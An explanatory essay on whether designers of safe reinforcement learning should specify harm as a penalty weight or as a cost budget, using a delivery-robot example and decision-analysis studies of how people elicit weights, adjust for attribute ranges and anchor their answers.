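# Stating tradeoff weights or acceptable thresholds: evidence from decision analysis and its predictions for safe reinforcement learning

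## What is the difference between stating a weight and stating a threshold?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. The person who sets up the training usually cares about more than one thing. For example, a delivery robot should be quick and should not run into people, but past some point it can get quicker only by running into more of them. Somebody therefore has to put the tradeoff between usefulness and harm into numbers. One way is to state a weight, which is the amount of usefulness that one unit of harm cancels. Another is to state a threshold, which is the largest amount of harm that is acceptable.

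Decision analysts help people choose among options that have several good and bad features, and they faced the question of whether to state weights or thresholds long before anyone trained a robot. They call each measured feature an attribute. Elicitation is their word for questioning people to turn their preferences into numbers a model can use. Together with psychologists, they have spent decades studying how well people answer. Most of their evidence concerns shoppers, patients and planners, so applying it to engineers who train agents requires an inference. The mathematics connecting weights and thresholds applies to both groups without that inference, and under it the two kinds of statement are much more closely related than they sound.

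### A delivery robot

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot. Let $c$ be the expected number of collisions per 1,000 deliveries. Faster driving earns more reward and causes more collisions, and the best reward that any behaviour can achieve with $c$ expected collisions is

$$R(c) = 40\sqrt{c}$$

points per 1,000 deliveries. (The numbers are invented.) One collision allows a reward of 40, four allow 80, and sixteen allow 160. This curve is the robot's Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. It flattens as it rises: the first collision brings 40 points, while going from four collisions to five brings only 9.4.

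### Stating a weight

The standard model in decision analysis is the additive value function. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give its normalised form, which in slightly different notation is

$$v(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an option's level on attribute $i$. The function $v_i$ turns that level into a score, from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. The weight $w_i$ scales the score, and the weights add up to 1.

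For the robot, let reward run from 0 to 160 and collisions from 16 (worst) to 0 (best), with scores that rise in a straight line. Then

$$v = w_R \frac{R}{160} + w_C \frac{16 - c}{16}.$$

Avoiding one collision adds $w_C/16$ to the total and earning one more point adds $w_R/160$, so a collision offsets $10\,w_C/w_R$ points. With equal weights, that is 10 points, but it would be 20 if the worst case considered were 8 collisions instead of 16. Weights determine the tradeoff between attributes only when combined with the attributes' ranges, which is why swing weighting, a common elicitation method, has people judge the value of moving each attribute from its worst level to its best.

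Adding up the scores assumes that the person's tradeoffs among any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition, called mutual preferential independence, holds. If the company also cared about noise, the number of points that make up for a collision would have to be the same for a loud robot and a quiet one. In *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, a guide to the psychology behind such models, Morton and Fasolo call a failure to find properly independent criteria "a serious trap for the unwary analyst".

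Reinforcement learning uses a stripped-down version of the same model. The designer subtracts safety cost from reward and trains the agent to maximise what remains:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi).$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation. $J_R(\pi)$ is the reward the policy earns on average, $J_C(\pi)$ is the safety cost it incurs on average, and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. The scores and ranges have gone, and $\lambda$ is directly a rate of exchange, in points per collision. For the robot the problem becomes

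$$\max_c \; 40\sqrt{c} - \lambda c.$$

Taking slightly more risk adds $20/\sqrt{c}$ to the reward per additional collision and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. The two are equal at $c = 400/\lambda^2$, so a penalty coefficient of 10 produces 4 collisions per 1,000 deliveries and a reward of 80.

### Stating a threshold

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent's task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn it into a constrained Markov decision process by adding one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the problem is

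$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\Big].$$

$C_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything that might happen while the agent follows policy $\pi$. The designer has to supply the threshold $d$, called the cost budget. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a training algorithm, still uses this definition. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks it among the most popular and attributes this partly to the constraint having the same mathematical structure as the reward.

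For the robot, we ignore discounting and let $c$ be the average number of collisions per 1,000 deliveries. With a budget of 4 collisions, the problem is to maximise the reward $40\sqrt{c}$ subject to $c \le 4$. More collisions always allow more reward, so the best policy uses the full budget and earns a reward of 80, which is the same behaviour that a penalty of 10 per collision gave.

### Two descriptions of one outcome

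This is not a coincidence. Raising the budget from 4 to 4.1 raises the best reward from 80 to about 80.99, or roughly 10 points per extra collision. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the constraint. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate it with a firm that has a fixed stock of raw material. The firm would pay the shadow price for one more unit, because the unit would bring that much extra profit. The notes also prove that, for smooth problems, the shadow price equals the multiplier that turns the constrained problem into a penalised one. For the robot, a budget of $d$ has a shadow price of $20/\sqrt{d}$.

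| Cost budget $d$ (collisions per 1,000 deliveries) | Best reward | Shadow price, and the penalty coefficient with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 10 |
| 16 | 160 | 5 |

Every binding threshold therefore implies a weight, and every weight produces some level of harm. A designer who refuses to put a price on collisions and merely caps them at 4 has still built a robot that gives up 10 points to avoid the next one. That doesn't mean the designer believes a collision is worth 10 points. The limit may have come from a regulation, or from a guess. The price follows from the limit and the frontier together, and the designer may never have looked at it. (If the limit doesn't bind, because the agent would stay below it anyway, the shadow price is zero.)

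Converting a weight to a threshold needs no special conditions. If a policy is best under the weighted penalty and has cost $k$, then no policy with cost $k$ or less can earn more reward, because it would also have scored higher under the penalty. The reverse does need conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that for reinforcement learning it is enough that rewards are bounded, some policy meets the threshold with room to spare, and the agent may use any policy, including one that randomises.

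Randomising matters because it lets the agent blend behaviours. Paternain and colleagues show that for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and cost are both averages of theirs. The frontier therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and each point on it is a best choice at some rate of exchange between reward and cost. Outside reinforcement learning, this is not guaranteed. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a small counterexample: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit $\epsilon$ that lies between 0 and 1. No penalty coefficient gives a solution at the limit. With a coefficient below 1, the penalised solution ignores the limit completely, and with a coefficient above 1, it drives $\sin x$ to zero, where the objective is at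 its worst.

Even in reinforcement learning, the right weight may not determine what the agent does. Suppose a robot can drive fast, with 9 collisions and 120 points, or slowly, with 1 collision and 40 points. At a penalty of 10 per collision, both styles score 30, and so does every mixture of the two. At any higher penalty the robot always drives slowly, and at any lower one it always drives fast. A budget of 4 collisions, however, has a single best solution, which is to drive fast three eighths of the time for a reward of 70. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that the correct weight may leave infinitely many policies tied for best, with no guarantee that the one training finds will respect the limits. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a patrolling agent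 that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed combination of rewards for visiting the regions can ensure that the agent learns to do this.

The equivalence between weights and thresholds is a very good guide to which outcomes are reachable and a somewhat weaker guide to training. Reachability is what matters for deciding how people should express what they want. If a weight and a threshold can describe the same robot, any advantage of one over the other must come from how well people can supply the number.

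### Hard and soft thresholds

A hard threshold excludes every option that breaks it, while a soft threshold only makes those options less attractive. Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz describe shoppers who use hard thresholds, first discarding every product that fails a cutoff and then comparing the rest. Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, interprets earlier evidence as a sign that people may treat their own limits as soft. In his model, a product that violates a limit loses value but can still be chosen.

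A soft threshold needs a second number, the penalty for exceeding it. Suppose the robot loses $p$ points for each expected collision beyond the fourth. If $p$ is 10 or more, it stops at 4 collisions, just as it would under a hard limit. If $p$ is 5, it goes on to 16, just as it would with a penalty of 5 for every expected collision, so the stated limit of 4 has no effect on its behaviour.

Safety researchers also use "hard" and "soft" in another sense. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) calls the cumulative cost budget "soft" because it holds on average, so single runs can break it, and reserves "hard" for a condition that must hold at every step. The budget of 4 rules out every policy with a higher expected cost, so it is a hard limit on policies, but it is only a soft limit on what happens in any one week. If the robot averages 4 collisions per 1,000 deliveries and collisions happen independently,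 about 37% of batches of 1,000 deliveries will contain 5 or more. Someone who says "no more than four" may well not mean to allow this.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that turning hard requirements into penalties weakens accountability. A stated level is a claim that others can check, and anyone who raises it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They limit the argument to requirements that are truly non-negotiable, and accept that penalties may suit a quantity that is one preference among several.

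### What each question demands of the person

To state a weight, a person needs a rate of exchange between unlike things. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value tradeoff as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another, and identifies twelve important mistakes that people frequently make in settling on one. This is harder in machine learning because a reward point often stands for nothing outside the training code. If a point stood for a euro of profit, "how many points is a collision worth?" would be an unpleasant but intelligible question. Ramirez and colleagues note that a coefficient has meaning only relative to the scales of the quantities it connects, so the designer has no obvious place to start.

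Before setting weights, an analyst needs the score functions $v_i$, which are also hard to get right. Smith and Dyer show how a reasonable answer can distort them. In their example, a person values a life as its quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect health, times the square root of its length in years, times a factor for consumption. The analyst asks which quality lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, and the natural answer is 0.6. In the additive model, however, "halfway" means that the person would give up the same number of years for each half of the improvement. If each trade starts from 50 years, the midpoint is about 0.45, and the person would give up 40 years for either half. An analyst who accepts the natural answers can end up with a model that ranks options wrongly. This is a worked example, not an experiment, so it shows that the error is possible but not how often people make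 it.

Stating a threshold seems to involve much less than stating a weight. A threshold is one level on one scale, in that scale's own units, and nobody has to mention reward. Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues (1981) write in *Guidance for Decision*, a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, that thresholds are attractive because a planner who sets a "good enough" level for each goal does not have to resolve the conflicts between goals. They add that if the levels are too high, it may be impossible to meet them all.

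Keeney (1974), in *Thoughts on the Establishment of Standards*, argues that a sensible limit depends on the available alternatives and on what people would trade for what. A government limiting radiation from nuclear power plants should not consider health effects alone, because although less radiation is always better, a very low limit makes electricity very expensive. Combining a strict limit on radiation with a strict limit on price can leave no plant that anyone could legally build, which Keeney remarks had already happened with standards of this sort. He even proposes that the government could drop the limit and decree an official rate of substitution between radiation and cost, which would lead to the same plant if set correctly.

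Suppose the robot's manager firmly believes that avoiding a collision is worth 10 points. If the frontier is $40\sqrt{c}$, her collision budget should be 4. In a district where the same risks earn half as many points, the frontier is $20\sqrt{c}$ and her budget should be 1. Where they earn twice as many, it should be 16. The right threshold changes from 1 to 16 even though her values stay the same. To state it well, she needs the exchange rate between points and collisions, which the threshold question seemed not to require. She also needs some idea of the frontier, which she usually doesn't have before training.

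Ramirez and colleagues would disagree with part of this. They think constraint levels transfer well from one task to another and penalty coefficients don't. I think both sides are right about different cases. If a law or contract fixes the level, the level stays the same and the matching coefficient has to be found again for each task. If the level is only someone's best guess at a good compromise, the level should change between tasks, while the rate of exchange stays stable if it is in meaningful units.

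### Three meanings of "easier"

Researchers who prefer constraints often say they are easier to specify. Achiam and colleagues write that stating constraints alongside a reward "can be more convenient" than designing behaviour through the reward alone, and Paternain and colleagues call specifying the constrained problem "often considerably simpler". Neither group reports asking designers whether they find this true. It is also unclear what evidence would confirm the claim, because "easier" can mean at least three things.

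A question can be easier in the sense that it takes less effort, so the person answers faster, finds it less taxing, or needs fewer attempts. Ramirez and colleagues report that a search over penalty coefficients took seven full training runs to train a network with half of its parameters removed, while a constrained method can do it in one. That saves effort in hitting a target somebody has already chosen, but the comparison leaves out the effort of choosing the target.

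"Easier" can also mean that people answer more consistently. They give the same answer when asked again or when only the wording changes, and they adjust it when something relevant changes, such as an attribute's range or the frontier.

It can also mean that the answer leads to an outcome the person endorses on reflection, after seeing what it sacrifices and what else was possible. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote a warning that people may pursue objectives "that would not be most critical to them upon reflection". Someone who states a number quickly and reliably might still not endorse the outcome it leads to.

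A budget of zero collisions takes a second to state, and most people who state it today would state it again tomorrow, so it does well on effort and consistency. But on the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$ it also means a reward of zero, because the robot stays parked. The implied penalty per collision is infinite, so no finite penalty would reproduce the result. A manager who wanted parcels delivered would retract this budget as soon as she saw the parked robot. With a penalty coefficient, she might have struggled for an hour and said 9 on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, but been content with the robot that either number produced.

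## How are weights elicited, and do people adjust them when the range changes?

The manager who said 9 on Monday and 11 on Tuesday was trying to come up with a penalty in one step. Decision analysts usually ask narrower questions and calculate the weight from the answers, and they have three standard procedures for doing this. The resulting weights should change when an attribute's range changes, and researchers have tested whether they do since the 1970s. People usually adjust too little, and the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the procedure.

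Suppose the company now has to choose among several robots. Their average delivery times range from 20 to 60 minutes, and their collisions range from 0 to 10 per 1,000 deliveries. The manager would let the average delivery take 4 minutes longer to avoid one collision per 1,000, whatever the starting delivery time and number of collisions. An analyst wants to find out this tradeoff rate.

### What the respondent hears

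Direct importance rating is the simplest procedure. The analyst asks, "Which matters more to you, delivery time or avoiding collisions? Give that one 100 points. How many points does the other deserve?" Dividing each number by the total gives weights that add up to 1. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, asked people who were comparing three cars to rate price, fuel economy, performance and style this way, and told them to disregard the data on the cars while they did so. Most of them found this straightforward. But "avoiding collisions" could mean avoiding one or avoiding a thousand, and the analyst never learns which the respondent meant.

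In swing weighting, the analyst names the amounts. The analyst might say, "Imagine a robot that takes 60 minutes and has 10 collisions. You can cut the time to 20 minutes or the collisions to zero. Which would you do first?" The improvement chosen first gets 100 points, and the analyst asks how much the other is worth by comparison. If there are more attributes, the analyst continues until every improvement has a number, then divides each number by the total to get the weights. The manager values 10 fewer collisions as much as saving 40 minutes, so if she is consistent, she gives both improvements 100 points, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

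*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) still calls swing weighting "widely applied", and *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) prefers it because it needs few pairwise comparisons and non-experts can follow it. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, objects that swing weighting makes respondents judge unnatural combinations in which all attributes but one are at their worst. A robot that is both the slowest and the most dangerous, for example, is hard to picture because slow robots are usually safer. The case study uses a more general version of the method that avoids these extreme cases and produces a set of possible weights instead of a single answer.

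In the tradeoff procedure, the manager never rates anything. She adjusts one option until she likes it exactly as much as another. "Robot A takes 60 minutes and has no collisions. Robot B has 10 collisions. How fast would B have to be for you to like them equally?" Her answer is 20 minutes, because B has to save 40 minutes to make up for 10 collisions. If she likes them equally, their total values must be equal:

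$$w_T \, v_T(60) + w_C \, v_C(0) = w_T \, v_T(20) + w_C \, v_C(10).$$

The worst levels score 0 and the best levels score 1, so this reduces to $w_C = w_T$, and both weights are again 0.5. The analyst has to do some algebra, but the manager only has to compare robots. Even so, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, describe such questions as "sometimes complex, often difficult to understand, and seldom realistic". A starting figure from the analyst may also anchor the manager's answer.

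### Why a weight must grow with its attribute's range

Now suppose the supplier withdraws its most dangerous models, so that no remaining robot has more than 2 collisions. A collision is still worth 4 minutes to the manager, but the collision score's range from 0 to 1 now covers 2 collisions instead of 10. Going from worst to best on collisions is therefore worth only 8 minutes, while going from worst to best on time is still worth 40. The weights should be in the ratio 1 to 5, or about 0.17 for collisions and 0.83 for time.

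If she keeps 0.5 and 0.5, the model prices a collision at

$$\frac{0.5/2}{0.5/40} = 20 \text{ minutes}.$$

That is five times her real rate, and it can easily change which robot she buys. Suppose one robot takes 30 minutes and has 1 collision, and another takes 20 minutes and has 2. She should prefer the faster one, because it saves 10 minutes and she considers the extra collision only as bad as 4 extra minutes. The model with the old weights picks the slower one because it treats the extra collision as equivalent to 20 minutes.

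The error reverses when the range grows. If she starts with the correct weights for a range of 2 collisions and keeps them when the range widens to 10, they treat one collision as equivalent to only 0.8 minutes. Outdated weights overstate the importance of harm when the worst available option becomes safer and understate it when that option becomes more dangerous.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general rule. Changing the range must not change how much a given improvement contributes to the total. If the new range covers $T$ times as much value as the old one, the weight $w$ should become

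$$w' = \frac{T w}{T w + (1 - w)}.$$

For the robots, $T$ is 0.2 and the formula gives a collision weight of 0.17. $T$ measures value, which need not be proportional to the number of collisions. If the manager thought that the first two collisions did half as much damage as all ten, $T$ would be 0.5, and the weight should fall only to 0.33. A researcher therefore needs to know the shape of a person's value function, as well as the two ranges, to tell whether that person has adjusted correctly.

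### How far people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students rate the importance of six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. Then they changed the range of one attribute and asked for the weights again. The instructions told the students to take ranges into account. Twenty students produced 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. But the required changes were typically under 20%, so ordinary variation between two attempts could have hidden some real adjustment.

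They therefore tried again with a problem they call absurdly simple. Students read about three cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, and about an experimenter who considered mileage twice as important as the car's weight. The students then had to say whether the importance numbers should change if someone found a way to double all three mileages. Doubling the range should change the ratio from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 answered that nothing should change and five gave the correct numbers. Another group read a version that told them the numbers should change. Fourteen of them changed the numbers in the wrong direction, and 13 couldn't produce numbers that added up to 1. The researchers suspect that the wording confused this group, so its results are weaker evidence.

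To compare procedures, it helps to have a measure of partial adjustment. Monat credits one to von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Their range sensitivity index first turns each weight into odds, $o = w/(1-w)$, and then divides the change a person made by the change the person should have made:

$$\text{index} = \frac{o_{\text{stated}} - o_{\text{old}}}{o_{\text{correct}} - o_{\text{old}}}.$$

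An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. When the collision range shrinks from 10 to 2, the manager's odds should fall from 1 to 0.2. If she lowers the collision weight from 0.5 to 0.375, her odds are 0.6 and her index is 0.5. The model then treats a collision as equivalent to 12 minutes, three times her real rate, so an index of 0.5 can still leave a large error in the tradeoff rate.

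Von Nitzsch and Weber tested a direct ratio method, in which people compare the importance of attributes, and a regression procedure, which derives weights statistically from judgments. People adjusted too little with both, but the bias was smaller with regression. The size of the adjustment is less clear. In a table, Monat lists their index values as 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, but in the text he describes the adjustments as "typically half" of what the theory requires. The table gives the same mean for a study by Gedenk and Sattler, so one of the entries may be a mistake. For the robot manager, an index of 0.34 would mean a tradeoff of 14.6 minutes per collision, and an index of 0.5 would mean 12. Both are far from the 4 minutes that full adjustment would give.

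*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) provides the most useful comparison, testing all three procedures in two experiments. Swing weights and tradeoffs responded to the range, though less than the theory requires, while direct ratings didn't respond. The index values below are Fischer's results as Monat reports them. The figures in minutes show what such values would mean for the robot manager, whose correct figure is always 4 minutes.

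| Procedure | Index | Minutes per collision when the range shrinks from 10 to 2 | Minutes per collision when it grows from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 18.1 | 1.2 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| Tradeoff | 0.63 to 0.78 | 9.9 to 7.5 | 2.8 to 3.3 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Fischer explains the differences by how much each task makes people compare value across attributes. A direct rating requires hardly any such comparison. For a swing weight, the manager compares two improvements, and for a tradeoff she has to match them exactly. Even exact matching still leaves some error. If the slow robot takes 60 minutes with no collisions, she should accept a robot with 2 collisions if it takes 52 minutes or less, but with an index of 0.78 she would insist on about 45. Fischer also found that tradeoffs gave more weight to the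 most important attribute than the other procedures did, so a higher index doesn't prove that the weights are right in other respects.

Swing weighting does not always work as well as it did for Fischer. Stewart and Ely (1984), as summarised by Monat, used it to assess the results of pollution control and found that the weights responded only weakly to changes in range. They suspected that people were expressing "general values or attitudes toward the criteria, not specific tradeoffs among them".

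Beattie and Baron (1991) argued that people have a "true weight" for an attribute, which stays the same across contexts. Monat reports that weights didn't respond to the range in five of their six experiments. They responded substantially in the sixth, which used leadership and interpersonal skills, measured on arbitrary scales that the researchers had designed so that nobody could connect them to past experience. People probably relied on the options in front of them because they had no other way to judge whether a difference was large. But Goldstein (1990) found that graduate students changed their weights when the range of apartment rents changed, even though rents are familiar. He didn't calculate an index, so it isn't clear whether they changed their weights enough.

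### Better questions or fixed scales?

One response to these results is to treat them as errors and ask better questions. Fischer preferred swing weighting and tradeoffs for this reason. In their 1993 review of the research, Weber and Borcherding advised analysts not to use methods that rely on judgments of importance.

Monat thinks this misdescribes people, who have fairly stable ideas about what matters and are reluctant to change them just because a new option has appeared. In his example, several bridge designs all far exceed a safety standard, so an analyst might give safety a tiny weight because the differences in safety hardly matter. The person in charge still considers safety vital, even though the small differences in it are unimportant, and may well refuse to write down a low number for safety, especially if others will read it.

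Monat proposes to hold the scales constant instead of adjusting the weights. Analysts often use a local scale, which runs from the worst current option to the best. Monat's global scale runs from a level the person would call terrible to one they would call excellent, whether or not any current option reaches those levels. Adding or removing an option doesn't change the global scale, so the weight can stay the same.

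His main example is a buyer who gives price an importance of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs \$16,100, a Saturn \$16,000 and a Cavalier \$15,900. The Accord gets 26 miles per gallon to the Cavalier's 22, and scores three points higher on both performance and style. On local scales, the \$200 between the cheapest and most expensive cars covers the entire price scale. If the buyer doesn't adjust the weights for range, the Cavalier gets 7.0 points, the Saturn 4.1 and the Accord 3.0.

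Monat then works out what the weights should be if the buyer's 0.7 referred to a price range of \$8,000. Each price weight implies a dollar value for the Accord's advantages over the Cavalier, which the buyer can compare with the extra \$200:

| Adjustment for range | Price weight | Implied value of the Accord's advantages | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | \$86 | Cavalier |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.507 | \$194 | Cavalier |
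| Full | 0.179 | \$917 | Accord |

An index of 0.62, the value reported for swing weighting, is slightly too low for the buyer to choose the right car. On a global price scale from \$20,000 (terrible) to \$12,000 (excellent), the three prices score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, so price hardly separates the cars and the Accord wins easily. Monat deliberately made the example difficult for local scales by combining a very high weight on price with almost identical prices. With more typical numbers, the same insufficient adjustment would often leave the ranking unchanged.

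He also tested this on 42 students and staff at his university, using similar cars. When he combined importance ratings with global scales, the Accord came first and the Saturn second for everyone. With swing weights and local scales, the Accord came first for all but one person, and the Cavalier ranked ahead of the Saturn for six people. Of the participants, 67% preferred importance ratings and 21% preferred swing weighting. In a similar experiment with televisions, 23% of the swing-weight results put the third-best set ahead of the second-best. With electric guitars, the methods gave almost the same results.

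Some respondents seem to treat a question about a \$200 swing in price as a question about price in general. Among people for whom the two methods disagreed about the cars, the median importance weight for price was 0.36 and the median swing weight was 0.33, even though the swing was only \$200 and their own global scales typically covered \$10,000. Among people for whom the methods agreed, the median fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

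One problem with these experiments is that Monat counts an answer as correct if it matches his own expectation that nobody should choose the Cavalier over the Saturn. The Saturn costs \$100 more and offers one extra mile per gallon and one extra point for style, so a person who chooses the Cavalier because they would rather have the \$100 hasn't made a mistake.

Fixing the scale also doesn't guarantee that the weight fits it. The highest price people named as terrible was \$60,000 and the lowest was \$22,000, which is less than any of the three cars cost. Suppose two buyers agree on everything else and both give price a weight of 0.35, but one has a scale of \$10,000 and the other a scale of \$40,000. Each dollar then counts four times as much in the first buyer's model. The two may differ that much, or both might have given price 0.35 on any scale. Monat supposes that people have a range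 in mind, at least subconsciously, when they call one thing twice as important as another, but he accepts that this needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat replies that they didn't test his proposal because they never asked people for the ends of a global scale.

So a fixed scale keeps the rate of exchange consistent when a supplier withdraws a model, but somebody still has to compare amounts to get the rate right. Analysts can do both by asking swing questions about a wide, fixed range, as several groups cited by Monat have done. Monat objects that this corrects for the range twice, but it doesn't if the scores and the questions use the same endpoints. If both use 0 to 10 collisions, the robot manager's weights of 0.5 and 0.5 make one collision equivalent to 4 minutes, whichever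 robots are for sale.

### Choices shift with the range too

Both sides of this argument mostly assume that a person has a stable rate of exchange and that the difficulty is eliciting it. One way to test this assumption is to observe what people buy instead of asking them for weights. Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, did this in a laboratory. He offered people a better and a cheaper version of various products, such as 300 or 100 chocolate truffles, or they could buy neither. Some of the choices became real purchases, which gave people a reason to take them seriously.

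In some of these choices, the better version already cost more than it was worth to the buyer. Raising its price further widened the range of prices on offer, and more people bought the cheaper version, even though the increase should not affect whether that version is a good buy. On average, adding a seemingly irrelevant option made people willing to pay around 17% more.

The *Supplement to “Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice”* (2022) reports estimates of how the price range affects the weight people put on a dollar, based on 150 people who made 18 choices each. In Somerville's model, this weight is proportional to the price range raised to a power $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0, the range has no effect, and if it is −1, doubling the range halves the weight. His estimate is −0.34, so doubling the range lowers the weight by about 21%. Individual estimates varied widely, but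 about three quarters were negative.

People make the same kind of error when they state weights. If the price range doubles, the normalised weight on price should double relative to the other weights. Somerville's estimate implies that it grows by a factor of only 1.58, which corresponds to a range sensitivity index of about 0.58, close to what Fischer found for swing weighting. The conversion between such different experiments is rough, so the close match may be a coincidence. But Somerville's buyers were spending their own money and were never asked to judge importance or state a weight, so confusing questions can't be the whole explanation for insufficient adjustment.

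The effect doesn't always go in this direction, though. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, had 1,603 people rank four work contracts. Everyone saw one contract that paid £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and another that paid £2.70 for 12. The other two contracts widened the range of either pay or effort. This made almost no difference. When pay varied widely, 47.3% preferred the lighter contract to the better-paid one, compared with 48.1% when effort varied widely.

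The researchers then added two more kinds of work to every contract. This time, 30.5% of people preferred the lighter contract when pay varied widely, compared with 43.4% when effort varied widely. People gave extra weight to whichever attribute had the wide range, the opposite of what Somerville found. A small bonus for answering within 30 seconds had a similar effect even with the simpler contracts. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people can attend to only a few attributes at once, and that when a choice is complex or rushed, they look at the ones that vary most.

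This makes it hard to correct a stated weight after the fact. If people always made 60% of the needed adjustment, an analyst could add the missing 40%. But they may adjust too little in an easy comparison and too much in a complicated one, and the analyst won't know in advance by how much. It is safer to ask about the same tradeoff over two ranges and check whether the answers imply the same rate. If the manager's answers imply 4 minutes per collision over one range and 10 over another, the analyst can show her both figures and let her decide which she meant.

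The unit may also matter. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* proposes that people who state an amount of money think of prices outside the current decision, such as what similar goods cost, which makes them less sensitive to the options they are given. If that is right, a manager should give steadier answers in euros than in reward points, which have no price anywhere else. A penalty coefficient has no range to adjust for, but it still depends on the scale of the costs.

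## Do different ways of asking give the same tradeoff?

We can check a person's answers by asking about the same tradeoff over two ranges, or by keeping the range fixed and changing the question. If the manager considers a collision as bad as 4 extra minutes, her answers should imply that rate whether she assigns points, adjusts one robot until it is as good as another, or chooses between robots. In experiments, people who answer several kinds of question are usually consistent about which attribute matters most, but much less consistent about how much more it matters. The exchange rates their answers imply can differ by a factor of three or more.

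### Where the questioning starts

Some of the disagreement comes from anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. Suppose the company also cares about noise, and the manager thinks the full improvement in collisions is worth four times the full improvement in noise. In swing weighting, she gives collisions 100 points and works down to a number for noise. It should be 25, but she may stop at 40. In the simple multiattribute rating technique, an older method, she gives noise 10 points and works up to a number for collisions. It should be 40, but she may stop at 25. Either way, she would state a ratio of 2.5 instead of 4.

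*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports that Rezaei found this pattern in 2021, using a task with known correct weights. Both techniques gave the more important attributes too little weight and the less important ones too much, although they start from opposite ends of the importance ranking. In 2024, Rezaei and colleagues compared them with the best-worst method, in which people compare every attribute with the most important and the least important one, and found that this method produced weights that were further apart.

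The tradeoff procedure gives people no starting score, but they still have to start somewhere. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people about apartments that differed in monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), commute (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Rent mattered most to 85% of them. An analyst normally measures the other attributes against the most important one, so would ask how low the rent would have to fall from €1,500 to be as good as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5. Someone whose true answer is €1,000 may work down from €1,500 and stop at €1,100. The shorter commute then appears to be worth €400 instead of €500, so its weight is too low.

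The error reverses if the analyst uses the least important attribute as the yardstick. The analyst then asks how short the commute would have to be to match moving the shops from 500 metres away to 100. Someone whose true answer is 10 km may start at 15 km and stop at 12 km. Cutting the commute by 3 km then appears as good as the full improvement in distance to the shops, so the commute's weight is too high.

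Every participant answered both sets of questions, and the average weights moved as predicted:

| Attribute's importance to the participant | Yardstick: most important attribute | Yardstick: least important attribute | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Lowest | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

If every euro counts equally, these averages imply that someone who ranked rent first and the commute second would value the full cut in the commute at about €410 a month with one yardstick and about €540 with the other. Some individuals were far less consistent, and in the most extreme case the weight of the middle attribute changed by 0.66.

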